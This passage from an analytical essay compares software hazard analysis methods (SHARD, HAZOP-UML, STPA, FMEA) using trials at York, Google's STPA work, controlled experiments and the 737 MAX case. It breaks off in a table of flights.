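The York guidewords are close to the spacecraft failure modes, although the York researchers started from HAZOP and Lutz and Woodhouse started from FMEA. If software "failure" means a wrong output, the output can be wrong in only a limited number of general ways.

The researchers had first made a table with a precise phrase for each combination of data type and means of communication, such as "stuck at 0" for a yes/no signal. An industrial team that tried the table argued over the phrases, kept revising them, and then had to recheck finished pages to see whether the new wording suggested anything else. Its members said they would have preferred only the general words. They also thought the traditional HAZOP list was too long and less relevant to software. Pumfrey concluded that the most important function of guidewords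 is to start a discussion.

The UK Ministry of Defence had just published a draft safety standard under which it could require contractors to use HAZOP, but nobody had written adequate guidance on applying HAZOP to electronics and software. The ministry set up a panel from the defence and related industries, which led to Defence Standard 00-58, a set of guidelines for HAZOP on systems containing programmable electronics. The York researchers commented on the drafts, so the published standard and SHARD have much in common. The main differences are that SHARD has its own guidewords and does not require a full team at every stage. The standard also recommends working forwards from a system's inputs, while SHARD has analysts work backwards from the outputs.

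Pumfrey prefers working backwards because software can only do harm through its outputs. If no deviation in an output is hazardous, the analyst can pass quickly over everything that feeds only that output. An analyst working forwards has to follow every deviation through the whole program before learning whether it matters.

### The York trials

Four main trials shaped the method, all but one of them with engineers from British Aerospace companies.

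| System | Amount analysed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gun control on a frigate | About 70 entries | Mostly questions about how the existing system worked |
| Test and maintenance unit on an aircraft | 7 information flows in two days | Confirmed a suspected hazard missing from the earlier analysis |
| Computer-assisted brakes for a vehicle | 73 deviations on 9 flows, in about 300 hours | Substantial flaws in the proposed design |
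| Interlock between a frigate's two missile launchers | 2 flows at the first meeting, more later | Quickly reached the features that already worried the engineers |

The company in the aircraft trial had already completed a functional failure analysis, which applies similar prompts to a system's functions, so the two methods could be compared. For the seven flows, the SHARD team found every safety-related failure mode in the matching parts of the earlier analysis, plus the one extra hazard. This is weaker evidence for SHARD because some of the team had worked on the earlier analysis and knew its results, and someone had suspected the extra hazard before the session confirmed it. The team agreed that SHARD would have cost substantially more than the earlier method even if the meetings had gone smoothly.

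They had not gone smoothly. The team had five members, roughly as the draft standard recommended. It spent much of its time explaining the design notation, searching through large printouts and discussing questions that nobody present could answer. A reserved designer had to work with a forceful user representative. Pumfrey, who led the team, was the youngest person there and an outsider.

Two researchers working together at a whiteboard did much better on the brakes. Their 300 hours came to about four hours per deviation, including redoing much of the analysis at least twice as the design changed. Either researcher working alone made less progress per hour, and ran out of ideas or got stuck in detail. Pumfrey came to think that a full team suits only the top level of a design, which is also where chemical engineers use one.

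The danger with the launchers was that missiles fired from opposite ends of the ship could cross paths above it. The two controllers exchanged messages to prevent this, and had a second, indirect link in case the first failed. Pumfrey led the first meeting knowing nothing about the system. Within a day, the group had become particularly concerned about the second link and the way the software switched to it after a hardware fault. The company's own analyses had highlighted the same features. The prompts therefore led a newcomer quickly to the important features, though others in the meeting knew the system and probably already had concerns about it.

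The most favourable result comes from a smaller trial by Chris Harper, formerly of British Aerospace Airbus. He applied SHARD to a partly finished design and found a problem that the development team had discovered only when it tested the equipment on a rig. The analysis cost less than a twenty-fifth of the redesign that followed. This trial is closer to a test of foresight than the others, because the problem was real and competent engineers had missed it at the design stage. But Harper did his analysis in retrospect, and Pumfrey does not say whether Harper already knew about the problem. Pumfrey also warns that this single discovery distorts the cost comparison, and estimates that SHARD cost about the same in that trial as other methods.

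By 1999 at least two companies had provisionally recommended SHARD for their safety processes, but nobody had yet used it on a live project from start to finish.

### What the five words leave to the analyst

SHARD has further prompts for some of its guidewords. "Omission" can be total or partial, and if a message should repeat, the analyst can ask about one missing message, several in a row, or every third one. These can have quite different effects, since a program may tolerate one lost reading but not ten in a row.

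"Value" has no further prompts because, Pumfrey says, wrong values depend so much on the application that he and his colleagues could identify nothing general to add. This hardly matters for an angle, since the analyst can try too high, too low and stuck, but it matters more as the information becomes richer. Pumfrey notes that analysts of a digital telephone exchange can't work out the effect of every way the speech might be corrupted. He advises them to treat the speech as a single item and assume that the damaged call is to the emergency services. That is a sensible way to set the severity, but the analyst no longer specifies what the wrong value would be.

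During the launcher trial, engineers became confused about whether they had to design protection against every deviation the guidewords suggested. Pumfrey drew a diagram to separate the deviations that are *possible* in the system, those the guidewords *suggest*, and those the analysts *expect* because they can find a believable cause. He notes that some suggested deviations are impossible, and that the guidewords almost certainly miss some possible ones.

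Analysts can therefore miss a possible deviation either because the guidewords don't bring it to mind or because someone mentions it but the group can't think of a cause. HAZOP has the second weakness, which FMEA avoids by assuming the failure. SHARD partly addresses it by having analysts record the deviation even if they find no cause, and Pumfrey recommends a brief look at its effects in case a cause turns up later.

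The choice of system model also limited the results. At first the researchers considered only application software and assumed that the computer and its operating system worked. This assumption didn't hold for the brakes, where three processors voted on some critical information and relied on precise timing to decide which was in charge. A delay in the operating system could cause a hazardous output even if every line of the braking program was correct. The researchers added such causes to the worksheet and left them for other specialists to investigate.

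An early attempt to analyse an "object-oriented" design, which organises a program as a set of interacting objects, went worse, and Pumfrey calls it unsuccessful. The guidewords were the same, but the analysts needed to apply them to flows of information. The relationships between the objects did not correspond well to those flows, and the drawings did not have to show every flow.

Software that does exactly what its specification requires can still be dangerous. SHARD therefore has analysts check whether the intended behaviour of each flow is safe before they apply the guidewords. Pumfrey insists that they judge safety against the system's purpose, because the specification may be wrong. This is good advice, but analysts have no prompt to help them follow it.

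### Robots that work beside people

Guiochet applied the guidewords to diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of drawings that software engineers use to describe a system. The method, HAZOP-UML, uses three types of UML diagram, which show the robot's tasks and the conditions for each, the messages that pass between person and robot, and the robot's modes of operation. For a message, "no" means that nobody sends it, and "reverse" means that a group of messages comes in the opposite order.

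Guiochet reports on the walking aid for frail patients and two mobile robots with arms that share a factory floor with workers. The earlier mobile robot is from a project called PHRIENDS and the later one is from SAPHARI. The table adds together the deviations for tasks and messages.

| | PHRIENDS | Walking aid | SAPHARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviations considered | 1,694 | 993 | 2,520 |
| Deviations to which the analyst gave a meaning | 768 | 297 | 152 |
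| Deviations that led to a recommendation | 394 | 157 | 86 |
| Distinct hazards | 21 | 16 | 28 |

Each study took less than half a month of one person's work. The combinatorial explosion that Guiochet warns about did not happen, partly because most tasks had far fewer conditions than the standing-up task. The walking aid's 11 tasks had 45 conditions in total, about four each, and gave 317 deviations.

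The number of deviations is also a poor predictor of the number of hazards. The SAPHARI analyst found a meaning for only 6% of the deviations, compared with 45% for PHRIENDS, but still identified more hazards. Guiochet considers the three projects about equally complex, but a different person analysed each one. He acknowledges that analysts interpret the same guideword differently, so the percentages probably reflect the analysts' habits as well as the robots.

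Different prompts often lead to the same hazard. For the walking aid, the analyst arrived at "the robot causes the patient to fall" 51 times from the tasks and 37 times from the messages. Guiochet sees no problem in this, since the aim is a list of hazards and it doesn't matter which guideword produced each one. Repetition gives some protection against momentary inattention, but it may also make a study look more thorough than it is, because finding one hazard 88 times is no evidence that the prompts can find the others.

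Guiochet compared HAZOP-UML with another method once, for the walking aid. A safety analyst and robotics experts had held a workshop to list the robot's hazards, a method called preliminary hazard analysis. HAZOP-UML identified every hazard on the workshop's list and others, including that the robot could get in the way of medical staff during an emergency. That hazard was found only through the tasks. Two other hazards were found only through the messages: a sudden movement while the robot carries a patient on its seat, and frequent false alarms. The third type of diagram, which covers the robot's modes, gave another 215 deviations but no new hazards.

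The obstruction of medical staff is a good example of what the prompts can do, because the hazard is obvious once somebody mentions it, yet the workshop's experts missed it. It was new to those analysts, though people who move beds past hospital equipment surely knew about it already. Guiochet does not say whether the HAZOP-UML analyst had seen the workshop's list, which would make the list easier to match. The analyst also had detailed diagrams of every task, so we can't separate the effect of the guidewords from the effect of drawing the tasks.

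Guiochet notes that the method does not cover hazards of the machine itself, such as electric shock, because existing standards do, and that the diagrams do not record the surroundings. The same movement may be safe in good light and dangerous in poor light, but no guideword applies to the light unless someone has included it in the model.

### The failures that came later

In all these trials, researchers counted what analysts wrote down. Neither the York trials nor Guiochet's studies compared the worksheets with failures that later occurred in service.

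Pumfrey explains that such a comparison is hard for safety-critical systems because, once a system enters service, the people who analysed it hear nothing more unless there is an accident or incident, and these are rare. If 1% of projects had a serious accident and a better method halved that rate, researchers would need about 4,700 projects with each method to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. Pumfrey adds that running even one large project twice, once with each method, would be prohibitively expensive.

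Researchers could instead plant faults in a design and count how many each method finds. Pumfrey also sees problems with this, because a difference in results may be due to the analysts' skill if different people use the two methods, and people who use both carry ideas from the first analysis into the second. He also doubts that small invented examples contain the subtle hazards that cause trouble in real projects. Later researchers ran controlled trials despite these problems.

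Spacecraft are more promising for a follow-up, because they malfunction much more often than they cause accidents, and their operators write reports. Some failures almost certainly get past the analysts. The Mission Assurance Improvement Workshop (2009) prepared an FMECA guide for the American space industry because critical failures and unintended fault effects had surprised national space programmes during final testing or in orbit. The guide describes the problem as *late* identification, which could mean that analysts missed the failures or that they did the analysis too late to be useful.

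Lutz and Mikulski (2003) examined anomaly reports from seven spacecraft to study critical, unanticipated changes to requirements. Researchers could compare reports like these with the FMEA worksheets from before launch and sort the anomalies into three groups: those the analysts had listed and dealt with, those they had listed and dismissed, and those they had never listed. The size of the third group would be the most direct measure of what the prompts failed to anticipate.

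## STPA on Google's production software

An FMEA starts from things that can fail, but some accidents happen when every component works as designed. STPA exists mainly to address these accidents. In *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, Leveson argues that the older approach of making components more reliable is becoming less effective. She wants engineers to enforce limits on how the whole system behaves.

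*A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017) gives the example of an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993. The aircraft's software blocked the thrust reversers, which help slow an aircraft, until its sensors showed that it had landed. The software tested for a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut and for wheels turning at 72 knots or more. In unusual landing conditions, it kept the reversers blocked for nine seconds after touchdown, and the pilots could not override it. The aircraft ran off the runway and caught fire, although the software had done what its designers specified.

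Google's site reliability engineers, who keep the company's services running, used to look for hazards mainly by reviewing past outages for patterns (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, USENIX, 2024). This works well when there are plenty of outages to learn from, but it may not help with a failure that has never happened. The engineers' diagrams showed how data moved between programs but not which program controlled which, and some had more than 100 boxes. Google first used STPA in 2020 (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, *STPA for Software Systems*, 2025).

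### Losses, hazards and a control structure

Falzone and Treynor Sloss illustrate the method with a program called the quota rightsizer. Google gives some of its internal services a quota, the most computing capacity each may use. If a service consistently uses less than its quota, the rightsizer reduces the quota so the capacity doesn't sit idle.

In the first step of STPA, the analysts list the losses they want to prevent, meaning outcomes that the people responsible will not accept. They then list the hazards that could lead to each loss. For the rightsizer, one loss might be that customers can't use Google's products. The matching hazard is that an essential service has less capacity than it needs. This can go unnoticed for some time, because a service may cope with too little capacity overnight and fail only when traffic rises in the morning. The delay gives engineers a chance to correct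 the problem.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of commands and feedback. Each controller, which may be a person or a program, needs a goal, a way to act, a model of what it controls, and a way to observe what it controls. Falzone and Treynor Sloss take these four conditions from the cyberneticist W. R. Ashby and check each controller against them. A simplified control structure for the rightsizer has four arrows.

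| From | To | Type | What the arrow carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Rightsizer | Command | Rules for setting quotas, or an order to cancel a cut |
| Rightsizer | Quota system | Command | "Reduce this service's quota" |
| Quota system | Rightsizer | Feedback | The service's current usage |
| Rightsizer | Engineers | Feedback | Warning of a planned cut |

Analysts can find problems as soon as they have drawn the diagram, by looking for controllers that lack the information they need. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes a real Google system that analysts reduced to four boxes. They immediately noticed that one controller received no feedback from another, so it could not make its decisions properly. Most of Google's control structures have 10 to 15 boxes, even though the software may have millions of lines of code. Holthaus found that people learning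 the method in a two-day workshop had great difficulty choosing the right level of detail.

### From an unsafe command to its causes

In the third step, the analysts ask when each command would be unsafe. For "reduce this service's quota", the obvious answer to the prompt "provided when unsafe" is that the rightsizer reduces the quota below what the service needs. The other prompts might add further entries, such as a cut just before a seasonal rise in traffic, or the rightsizer leaving a large quota unused while another service runs short.

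Reversing the unsafe control action gives the requirement that the rightsizer must never reduce a quota below current needs. Falzone and Treynor Sloss consider this requirement only partly useful. Any engineer would agree with it, but it doesn't show how a carefully written rightsizer could still break it.

In the fourth step, analysts look for those causes by writing loss scenarios for each part of the control loop. The feedback example in the table comes from Google, and the others are invented to show what the analysts would look for.

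| Where things go wrong | Possible scenario |
|---|---|
| The rightsizer's decision | The usage figure is right, but the formula leaves no margin for busy periods |
| The feedback | The usage figure is too low |
| The path of the command | The rightsizer sends a correction to an earlier cut, but it never reaches the quota system |
| The quota system's response | The quota system applies the cut to the wrong service |

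Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that the feedback scenario "quickly jumped out" at them. Google calculated usage by using complicated rules to combine results from several data collectors. If the calculated usage was too low, the rightsizer would cut the quota while working as designed.

As an invented example, suppose a service uses 900 processors and ten collectors each report 90 of them. If six collectors stop reporting and the calculation treats the missing values as zero, the usage figure falls to 360. With a 20% margin, the rightsizer then sets the new quota at 432 processors, less than half of what the service is using.

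The prompts helped by directing attention to a neglected part of the system. Google's engineers had worked hard on the formula for adjusting quotas but understood the usage figure less well. Holthaus reports the same pattern elsewhere at Google, where most developers design the commands carefully and spend much less time, if any, on the feedback. Drawing attention to that feedback is probably the most convincing explanation of what STPA added. The prompt still relied on people who knew that the usage calculation was complicated. An analyst using SHARD instead of STPA would also have asked what happens if the usage figure is wrong, by applying the guideword "value" to it.

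Commands can also fail because of changes that seemed reasonable when engineers made them. Klein and colleagues give the example of a "rollback", in which an engineer returns a faulty service to its previous version. The new version doesn't need one of the old version's supporting programs, so somebody shuts that program down. Later, a bug appears in the new version and the engineer orders a rollback. The service receives the command, but the old version can't start without the missing program. The last row of the table would lead analysts to this kind of cause by prompting them to ask why a service might receive a command and not carry it out.

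### The 2021 outage

In 2021 the rightsizer received a wrong usage figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below its actual usage. Google had built in a delay of several weeks before any cut so that people could step in, but no one received a warning. When the delay ended, the cut took effect and caused a significant outage. Holthaus describes what appears to be the same incident, with a 30-day delay, and adds that there were signs of the coming cut but nobody was monitoring them.

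The first half of this outage closely matches the feedback scenario. The second half involves a different missing arrow, from the software to the engineers. An analyst could find it by asking why the engineers might fail to cancel an unsafe cut. Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe it as part of the outage but don't say that the analysis had also found it.

The match is evidence of foresight only if the analysts wrote the scenario before the outage. Neither account dates the analysis, and the wording suggests that it came afterwards. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that Google missed its chance to prevent the loss "because we weren't looking for it", which would be odd if a team had already identified the scenario. Holthaus says that Google has used STPA to analyse several outages involving missing or wrong feedback to people, and mentions this one as an example. Google had started using STPA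 by the time of the outage, so an earlier analysis is possible, but without a date the rightsizer can't count as a case of a scenario identified in advance.

Google's pilot study also examined past incidents. Tim Falzone and John Thomas of MIT reported on it in 2021. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in the design. Falzone and Thomas claim that the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if Google had done it at the start.

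If that is right, STPA cost far less than the outages surely would at a company of Google's size, since two people working half-time for five months is only five person-months of labor. But the claim is subject to hindsight bias, and the engineers may also have overestimated how seriously a design team would have taken the same warning before the outage. The figure of four is also hard to judge without the total number of major incidents, because four out of five would be much more impressive than four out of 40.

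### Road closures on Google Maps

A later case is better evidence because the analysts studied a system that Google had not yet built. The system would keep Google Maps up to date with road closures listed by an outside organisation. It would receive each complete list, compare it with the previous one, and add or remove closures to match. Theo Klein, the engineer who led the analysis, says that everyone who looked at the design approved it.

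The problem appears when an update fails. In this example, three roads are closed at various times.

| List received | Closures on the list | Closures on Google Maps afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First | I-95, 14th Street | I-95, 14th Street |
| Second | I-95, 14th Street, 25th Street | I-95, 14th Street (the request to add 25th Street fails) |
| Third | 14th Street, 25th Street | 14th Street |

When the third list arrives, the program compares it with the second. Both lists include 25th Street, so the program finds no change and sends no command to add it. The closure never reaches the map, so Google may direct drivers into a parade.

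The analysts had listed as a hazard that "Google Maps is out of sync" with the outside organisation's closures. The unsafe control action was that the program did not add a closure that was on the list but missing from the map. To explain how this could happen, they examined how the program decided what to add. It used the previous list as its model of Google Maps, and nothing in the design checked whether the map still matched that list.

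The sequence starts with a failed request, as Klein himself says in the 2025 Google Prodcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*. Klein and colleagues therefore exaggerate slightly when they present this as a case in which no component failed. An FMEA analyst who assumed that the request could fail might have found the same flaw by tracing the effects. But the design made the failure much worse, because a single failed request would leave the map wrong for as long as the road stayed closed.

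The team found three problems in the first session, which lasted an hour and a half. The developers asked for more, and the team eventually found seven design flaws in about 27 hours of work by five engineers, including the time spent correcting the design document. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, put the total at 26 hours. They estimate that finding the flaws during testing or after launch would have taken weeks or months, and say that the analysis prevented a major outage affecting every user in a region.

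The missing closure meets the main test for foresight because the analysts described a specific sequence of events before the system existed, in enough detail for engineers to fix the flaw. The claim that they prevented an outage is harder to assess, since testing might also have exposed the flaw and nobody knows how often requests to the map would have failed.

Google says that STPA finds "unknown unknowns", which it defines as risks that people are unaware of and not actively looking for. The missing closure was unknown in that sense to the people who approved the design, but software engineers in general already knew the remedy, which is to compare the intended state with the actual one. The podcast's host mentions that programs called operators do this in Kubernetes, a common system for running software. The prompts helped the team notice that it had left out a known precaution.

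### Doing a fifth of the work

Google rarely completes an STPA. Klein says his team usually does about 20% of one, because it finds so many problems in that part. For the road closures, the engineers examined about a fifth of the control structure. If the rest had flaws at the same rate, a full analysis would have found 35, which is 28 more than the team found. The true number is probably lower, since the team presumably began with the parts that worried it most.

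Jeffrey Snover, another Google engineer, says on the podcast that this departs from the approach taught at MIT. He argues that nuclear plant designers have to deal with every scenario, but a commercial software company can't afford to. Klein's team avoids ranking scenarios by probability because it seldom has enough data to estimate one. Instead, it considers how many ways a scenario could occur and, more importantly, how much it would cost to prevent. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, though a likely scenario may go unaddressed for a long time if it is expensive to prevent.

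A partial analysis can't produce what Klein and colleagues say STPA produces, a "comprehensive list" of all the ways a system can have a loss. Leveson appears to claim less. According to Surfing Complexity's *Safe by design?* (2020), a software engineer's notes on an MIT workshop, she warned in one of her slides that hazard analysis cannot prove a system safe and can only help people find problems.

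The results also depend on a fairly small number of specialists. Google began training in 2021 with a class of 40 and later developed a three-day workshop. The first workshop filled within days, but only about half of those registered came. Holthaus reports that most attendees so far have enjoyed the workshop but never tried STPA on their own systems. Google has since been preparing recorded lessons with templates, so that engineers can start before an expert joins them. Klein calls STPA a "question-prompting engine", but someone still has to know which answers to pursue.

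### Hundreds of scenarios, but no count of outages

By the end of 2024, Google had used STPA on some of its most complex systems. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that each analysis took engineer-weeks of work and that together the analyses found hundreds of scenarios before any caused an outage. The company has continued to use it since. Klein, Barroso and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA for Software Workshop*, report that Barroso has spent five years applying STPA and CAST, a related method for investigating accidents, to dozens of critical systems.

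These figures show that the prompts produce many scenarios that Google's engineers consider worth addressing, but not how many of them were new to the people who ran the systems, or how many would ever have happened. An ordinary design review of the same length would also have found some problems, and Google has not published a comparison.

Thomas and colleagues make the most direct claim of foresight, that STPA has several times identified critical flaws weeks before they led to a major outage. If dated documents support this, these cases are stronger evidence than the pilot, because no one could have shaped the scenarios to fit the events. But Thomas and colleagues don't name the systems or describe the scenarios. And since the outages happened anyway, Google would have known about the flaws for weeks without correcting them in time.

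All of this evidence comes from Google's own staff and from Thomas, who developed the procedure for writing loss scenarios. None of them reports how many outages the analysed systems later had, or how many of those were missing from the scenario lists. Google's engineers already write a review after a serious outage, so they could check each one against the lists, much as researchers could check spacecraft anomalies against FMEA worksheets.

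## Trials that compare the methods

Most of the evidence so far comes from one team using one method, which can't show whether another method would have found the same problems. To find out, some researchers have had analysts apply different methods to the same system and compared the results.

### A nuclear accident withheld from the analysts

In 2013 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), whose members include electricity companies, published a report comparing ways to analyse the digital controls of nuclear plants. Its project manager, Ray Torok, presented the work to advisers of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that September. According to the transcript, engineers at the member companies had complained that traditional failure analysis did not work as well as they wanted on digital equipment (NRC, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and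 Control Systems*, 2013).

One of EPRI's cases was high-pressure coolant injection, an emergency system that pumps water into a reactor. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a slide deck on STPA, lists this case as a "blind study" to see which methods could identify the accident. In a blind study, the analysts receive the design but don't know what went wrong with it.

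Leveson and Thomas claim that in some comparisons of this kind, only STPA found the cause. They are probably referring to EPRI's study, among others. But EPRI's study covered only one accident, and if only one team used each method, a good team could make its method look better than it is.

Suppose six teams analyse the same design, each with a different method, and each has a 20% chance of finding the accident. Exactly one team will find it in about 39% of such trials (6 × 0.2 × 0.8⁵). If one of the methods is STPA, the STPA team will be the only one to find it in about 7% of trials. A lone success for STPA would therefore be mildly surprising if the methods were equally good, but it would not prove that STPA is better. The result also depends on which accident is chosen, because STPA suits accidents caused by bad interactions between working parts, and FMEA suits those caused by a failed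 part such as a rusted bolt.

STPA's developers also seem to have had ties to the study. The transcript lists a John Thomas in EPRI's delegation, presumably the engineer who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*.

In his presentation, Torok suggested combining methods by starting with one that works backward from unwanted events, such as a fault tree, to decide where an FMEA is worth doing. His reason was that FMEA analysts can't tell what a faulty valve will do to a plant until they know how the plant uses it, and they end up tracing many failures that don't affect safety. He guessed that starting this way might cut an FMEA from 1,000 pages to 100.

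This saving depends on analysts listing the right unwanted events at the start. If they leave one out, they could drop an important failure, much as an STPA team could miss the backflow in the tank.

Torok also told the committee that faulty software can be safe if other parts of the plant guard against its effects. Charles Brown, who chaired the meeting, said he had never seen anyone deliver code without errors, however much they tested it, yet the systems worked. If they are right, a count of software faults is a poor measure of danger. EPRI concluded that no single method could handle all the complexities of digital hazards. Nuclear engineers have since developed a procedure that combines STPA with fault trees.

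### Twenty-one students in Stuttgart

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They knew of no earlier controlled experiment that compared all three, or even just fault trees and FMEA, although engineers had used those two for decades.

At the University of Stuttgart, 21 students in three groups of seven analysed the software that controls a train's doors, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system. Each group used each method once and analysed each system once, so a talented group or an easy system could not favour the same method every time.

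The students attended a one-hour lecture on safety engineering. For each method, they then had two hours of training and up to two hours to analyse a system. Each group combined its members' findings into one list of safety requirements for the software.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner published the mean, median and standard deviation of the scores. Each method produced only three lists, so these figures are enough to work out the individual scores, shown here from lowest to highest.

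| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 40%, 45%, 47% | 60%, 70%, 80% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 30%, 32%, 36% | 50%, 60%, 80% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 18%, 21%, 30% | 30%, 30%, 60% | 88 minutes |

The STPA group wrote the longest list for every system. The differences in list length between the three methods were statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.021 for STPA against FMEA. But the test used only three lists per method. It also treated the scores as independent, although they are shares that add up to 100% for each system, so a longer list from one group lowers the scores of the others.

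### What the Stuttgart scores measure

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner calculated what they call "recall" by dividing the number of requirements on each list by the total number that the three methods produced. Recall usually means the share of everything there is to find, but here a requirement that every group missed does not lower any group's score.

The scores also don't show whether the groups found different requirements. The mean shares for the three methods add up to exactly 100%. This can happen only if no two groups reported the same requirement for the same system, or if the researchers counted shared requirements more than once. Repeat counting is much more likely, because any group would surely write that the train's doors must stay closed while it is moving.

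Suppose the STPA list for a system had 44 requirements, the FMEA list 33 and the fault tree list 23. If the STPA list included everything on the other two, there would be only 44 different requirements, and the STPA group would have found them all. If the lists had nothing in common, there would be 100, and the STPA group would have missed 56. STPA's score would be 44% in both cases.

The share of types is a better measure of variety, but the two methods differed little on it. STPA averaged 70% and FMEA 63%, and the best FMEA group equalled the best STPA group. The researchers took their types, such as "missing feedback", partly from a NASA guidebook and partly from Leveson's classification of control flaws. STPA directs analysts to the flaws in Leveson's classification, so this measure probably favours it.

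Counting requirements may also favour STPA, because an STPA analyst can get a requirement just by reversing an unsafe control action, while an FMEA analyst has to work out what the software should do about a failure. Some of the extra STPA requirements may therefore be as obvious as the one for Google's quota rightsizer. The experiment did not measure how many requirements were correct or how much harm each would prevent.

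Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that fault trees and FMEA are more efficient than STPA because the groups using them finished sooner. Finishing time alone doesn't account for how many requirements each group wrote. On average, the STPA groups wrote 36% more requirements than the FMEA groups in 23% more time, or about 10% more per minute. The STPA groups also used nearly all of their 120 minutes and might have written more without the limit.

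### Students and practised analysts

Only five of the 21 students had studied safety analysis before. The experiment therefore measured what beginners can do with a method after two hours of training, which is useful for an organisation about to adopt one. The results are a poor guide to what an engineer with 20 years of FMEA experience would find, because FMEA depends on knowing how parts fail, and students have had little chance to learn that.

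Practice might help STPA more than the other two methods, though. The students rated the three methods similarly for ease of use, but they worked from step-by-step guides and descriptions of fairly small systems. They may therefore have had less trouble than Google's trainees in choosing the right level of detail for a control diagram.

Researchers can repeat such experiments with professionals. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report that Jung and colleagues compared two kinds of fault tree, first with seven academic staff and then with 11 industry experts. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner planned to evaluate their own three methods with industry experts, who would also be better placed to judge which requirements matter.

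### Similar results for a collision avoidance system

By contrast, *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2019) found that the two methods gave similar results for a forward collision avoidance system, which helps a car avoid hitting what is in front of it. The paper compared a new FMEA of the system with an earlier STPA.

The earlier analysis appears to be the one in *Hazard analysis of collision avoidance system using STPA*, which judged STPA by the number and quality of the hazards it identified and by the effort it required. It concluded that STPA is effective, efficient and only moderately demanding. If this is the same analysis, STPA results that looked impressive on their own looked ordinary when compared with those of an FMEA.

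The similarity has at least two possible explanations. The FMEA analysts may have already known the STPA results and reused ideas from them, a problem Pumfrey warned about. They may also have treated the software's functions as things that can fail, as the spacecraft analysts did. FMEA and STPA analysts would then be asking much the same questions, since "the braking command arrives late" is both a failure of a function and an unsafe control action.

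Similar results need not mean identical hazards. Two analysts can each report ten sensor problems and ten software problems without having one in common.

### Comparisons that favour STPA

In 2014 Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with ARP 4761, a recommended safety assessment process for aircraft that includes fault trees and FMEA. They used aircraft wheel brakes as the example. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's summary, STPA identified hazards that ARP 4761 left out, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations.

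STPA ought to do better in these areas because its control diagrams include people and programs, which a parts list may leave out, so the result is what we'd expect. But Leveson invented STPA, and people who develop a method usually know how to get the most out of it. They may unintentionally put less effort into the alternative. A fairer test would have supporters of each method carry out their own analysis and outsiders judge the results.

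*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also favours STPA, in this case over functional hazard analysis, in which analysts ask how each of a system's functions could fail. It compares how the methods work, how they deal with interactions between systems, and how good the resulting requirements are. These are reasonable grounds for choosing a method, but analysts can use a method that does well on all three and still fail to foresee the next accident.

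### Differences between analysts

Researchers who report that only one method found a hazard need to know how often two teams using the same method would disagree. Guiochet's robot studies suggested that differences between such teams can be large. In Stuttgart, the FMEA groups covered between 50% and 80% of the requirement types. This range is four times the average gap between FMEA and STPA, although differences between the three systems explain some of it.

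Suppose a system has 100 hazards and two teams use the same method, each with a 60% chance of finding any given hazard. If they work independently, on average the teams will find 36 of the same hazards, each will find another 24 that the other misses, and both will miss the remaining 16. If one team then switched to a new method that was no better or worse, a researcher could still truthfully report that 24 hazards were found only with the new method.

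Process Improvement Institute's paired HAZOP teams provide a baseline of this kind. Their findings overlapped by 80%. If this means that 80% of each team's list also appeared on the other's, and if the teams were independent, each team found about 80% of all the hazards. The real share is probably lower, because a hazard that is hard for one team to spot will often be hard for the other.

The trials therefore need at least two teams for each method and a record of which findings match. If FMEA and STPA teams agreed much less often than two FMEA teams did, analysts would be finding different hazards because of the method they used. Similar rates of agreement would mean that the choice of method hardly affects what they find.

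### Using two methods together

The Stuttgart experiment is fairly good evidence that STPA leads beginners to write more software requirements than FMEA does. The evidence that STPA leads analysts to different hazards is weaker, and comes mainly from Leveson and colleagues' work on the wheel brakes and from the claim about accidents withheld from the analysts. Sulaman and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that the difference is large for every system, especially when FMEA analysts consider functions as well as parts.

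A second analysis can be worthwhile even if neither method is better. In the example with 100 hazards, one team finds 60 on average and two teams together find 84. If the second team's method helped it find hazards the first team tends to miss, the total would be higher, reaching 100 if it found all 40 that the first had missed. If both teams tended to overlook the same hazards, the total could stay close to 60, even if their worksheets looked very different.

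## The Boeing 737 MAX: a deviation that was named and misjudged

The comparisons so far have mostly counted the hazards that analysts wrote down. By that measure, Boeing's analysts did well with the 737 MAX. They listed the deviation behind two crashes, which killed 346 people, more than two years before the first one.

### One sensor and a moving tail

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the model before it, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing's remedy included software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the large horizontal surface on the tail. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, says that MCAS acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle of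 attack rose above a threshold. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and if it is too large the wing stalls and loses lift.

The aircraft has a sensor for this angle on each side, but a high reading from either one was enough to activate MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. The US regulator, the FAA (2021), listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as separate safety issues.

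On three flights, the left sensor read far too high.

| Flight | Difference between the sensors | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | About 20° | Countered several commands, then switched off the stabiliser's electric motor | Landed safely |
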